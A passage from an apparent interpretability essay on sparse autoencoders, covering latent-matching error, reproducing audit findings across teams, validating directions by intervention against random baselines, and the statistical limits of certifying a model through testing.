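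$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over many inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths, a direction similarity of 0.95 and an activation similarity of 0.9, the error is 0.29, which is too high to pass. Using this error to predict which pairs would pass gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

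The second team could avoid the problem by using the first team's SAE. This would catch mistakes in the analysis, but it wouldn't show whether the finding depends on that particular SAE. The first team could do better by publishing the direction and the effect of removing it. Anyone with access to the model can then repeat the experiment without an SAE.

Publishing a direction works for positive findings. If an audit concludes that no latent is dangerous, there is no direction to publish, and a second dictionary might contain a dangerous latent that the first one lacked. Exact counts can also change when SAEs are retrained. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* retrained its SAEs with fully deterministic code and found a different number of inactive atoms, although some were still inactive.

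### Checking the result instead of the dictionary

A task can still succeed with a non-canonical dictionary if we check the result by intervention and on new data. Suppose removing a direction stops a model from writing insecure code, including on requests that weren't used to find the direction. The fix then works on those requests, even if the rest of the dictionary is wrong.

Interventions need controls, however. Chanin cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on interpretability scores, sparse probing and causal editing. An edit that a random baseline can match may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has found the model's features. But when Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's directions at their random starting values, its edits became significantly worse.

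Tests on new data also can't replace a complete list when the aim is to certify a model. If a model passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. After passing 10,000 tests, the model could still fail once in every 3,300 uses. Even this limit holds only for inputs like those in the tests, and the model might behave differently on a rare input that the tests left out.
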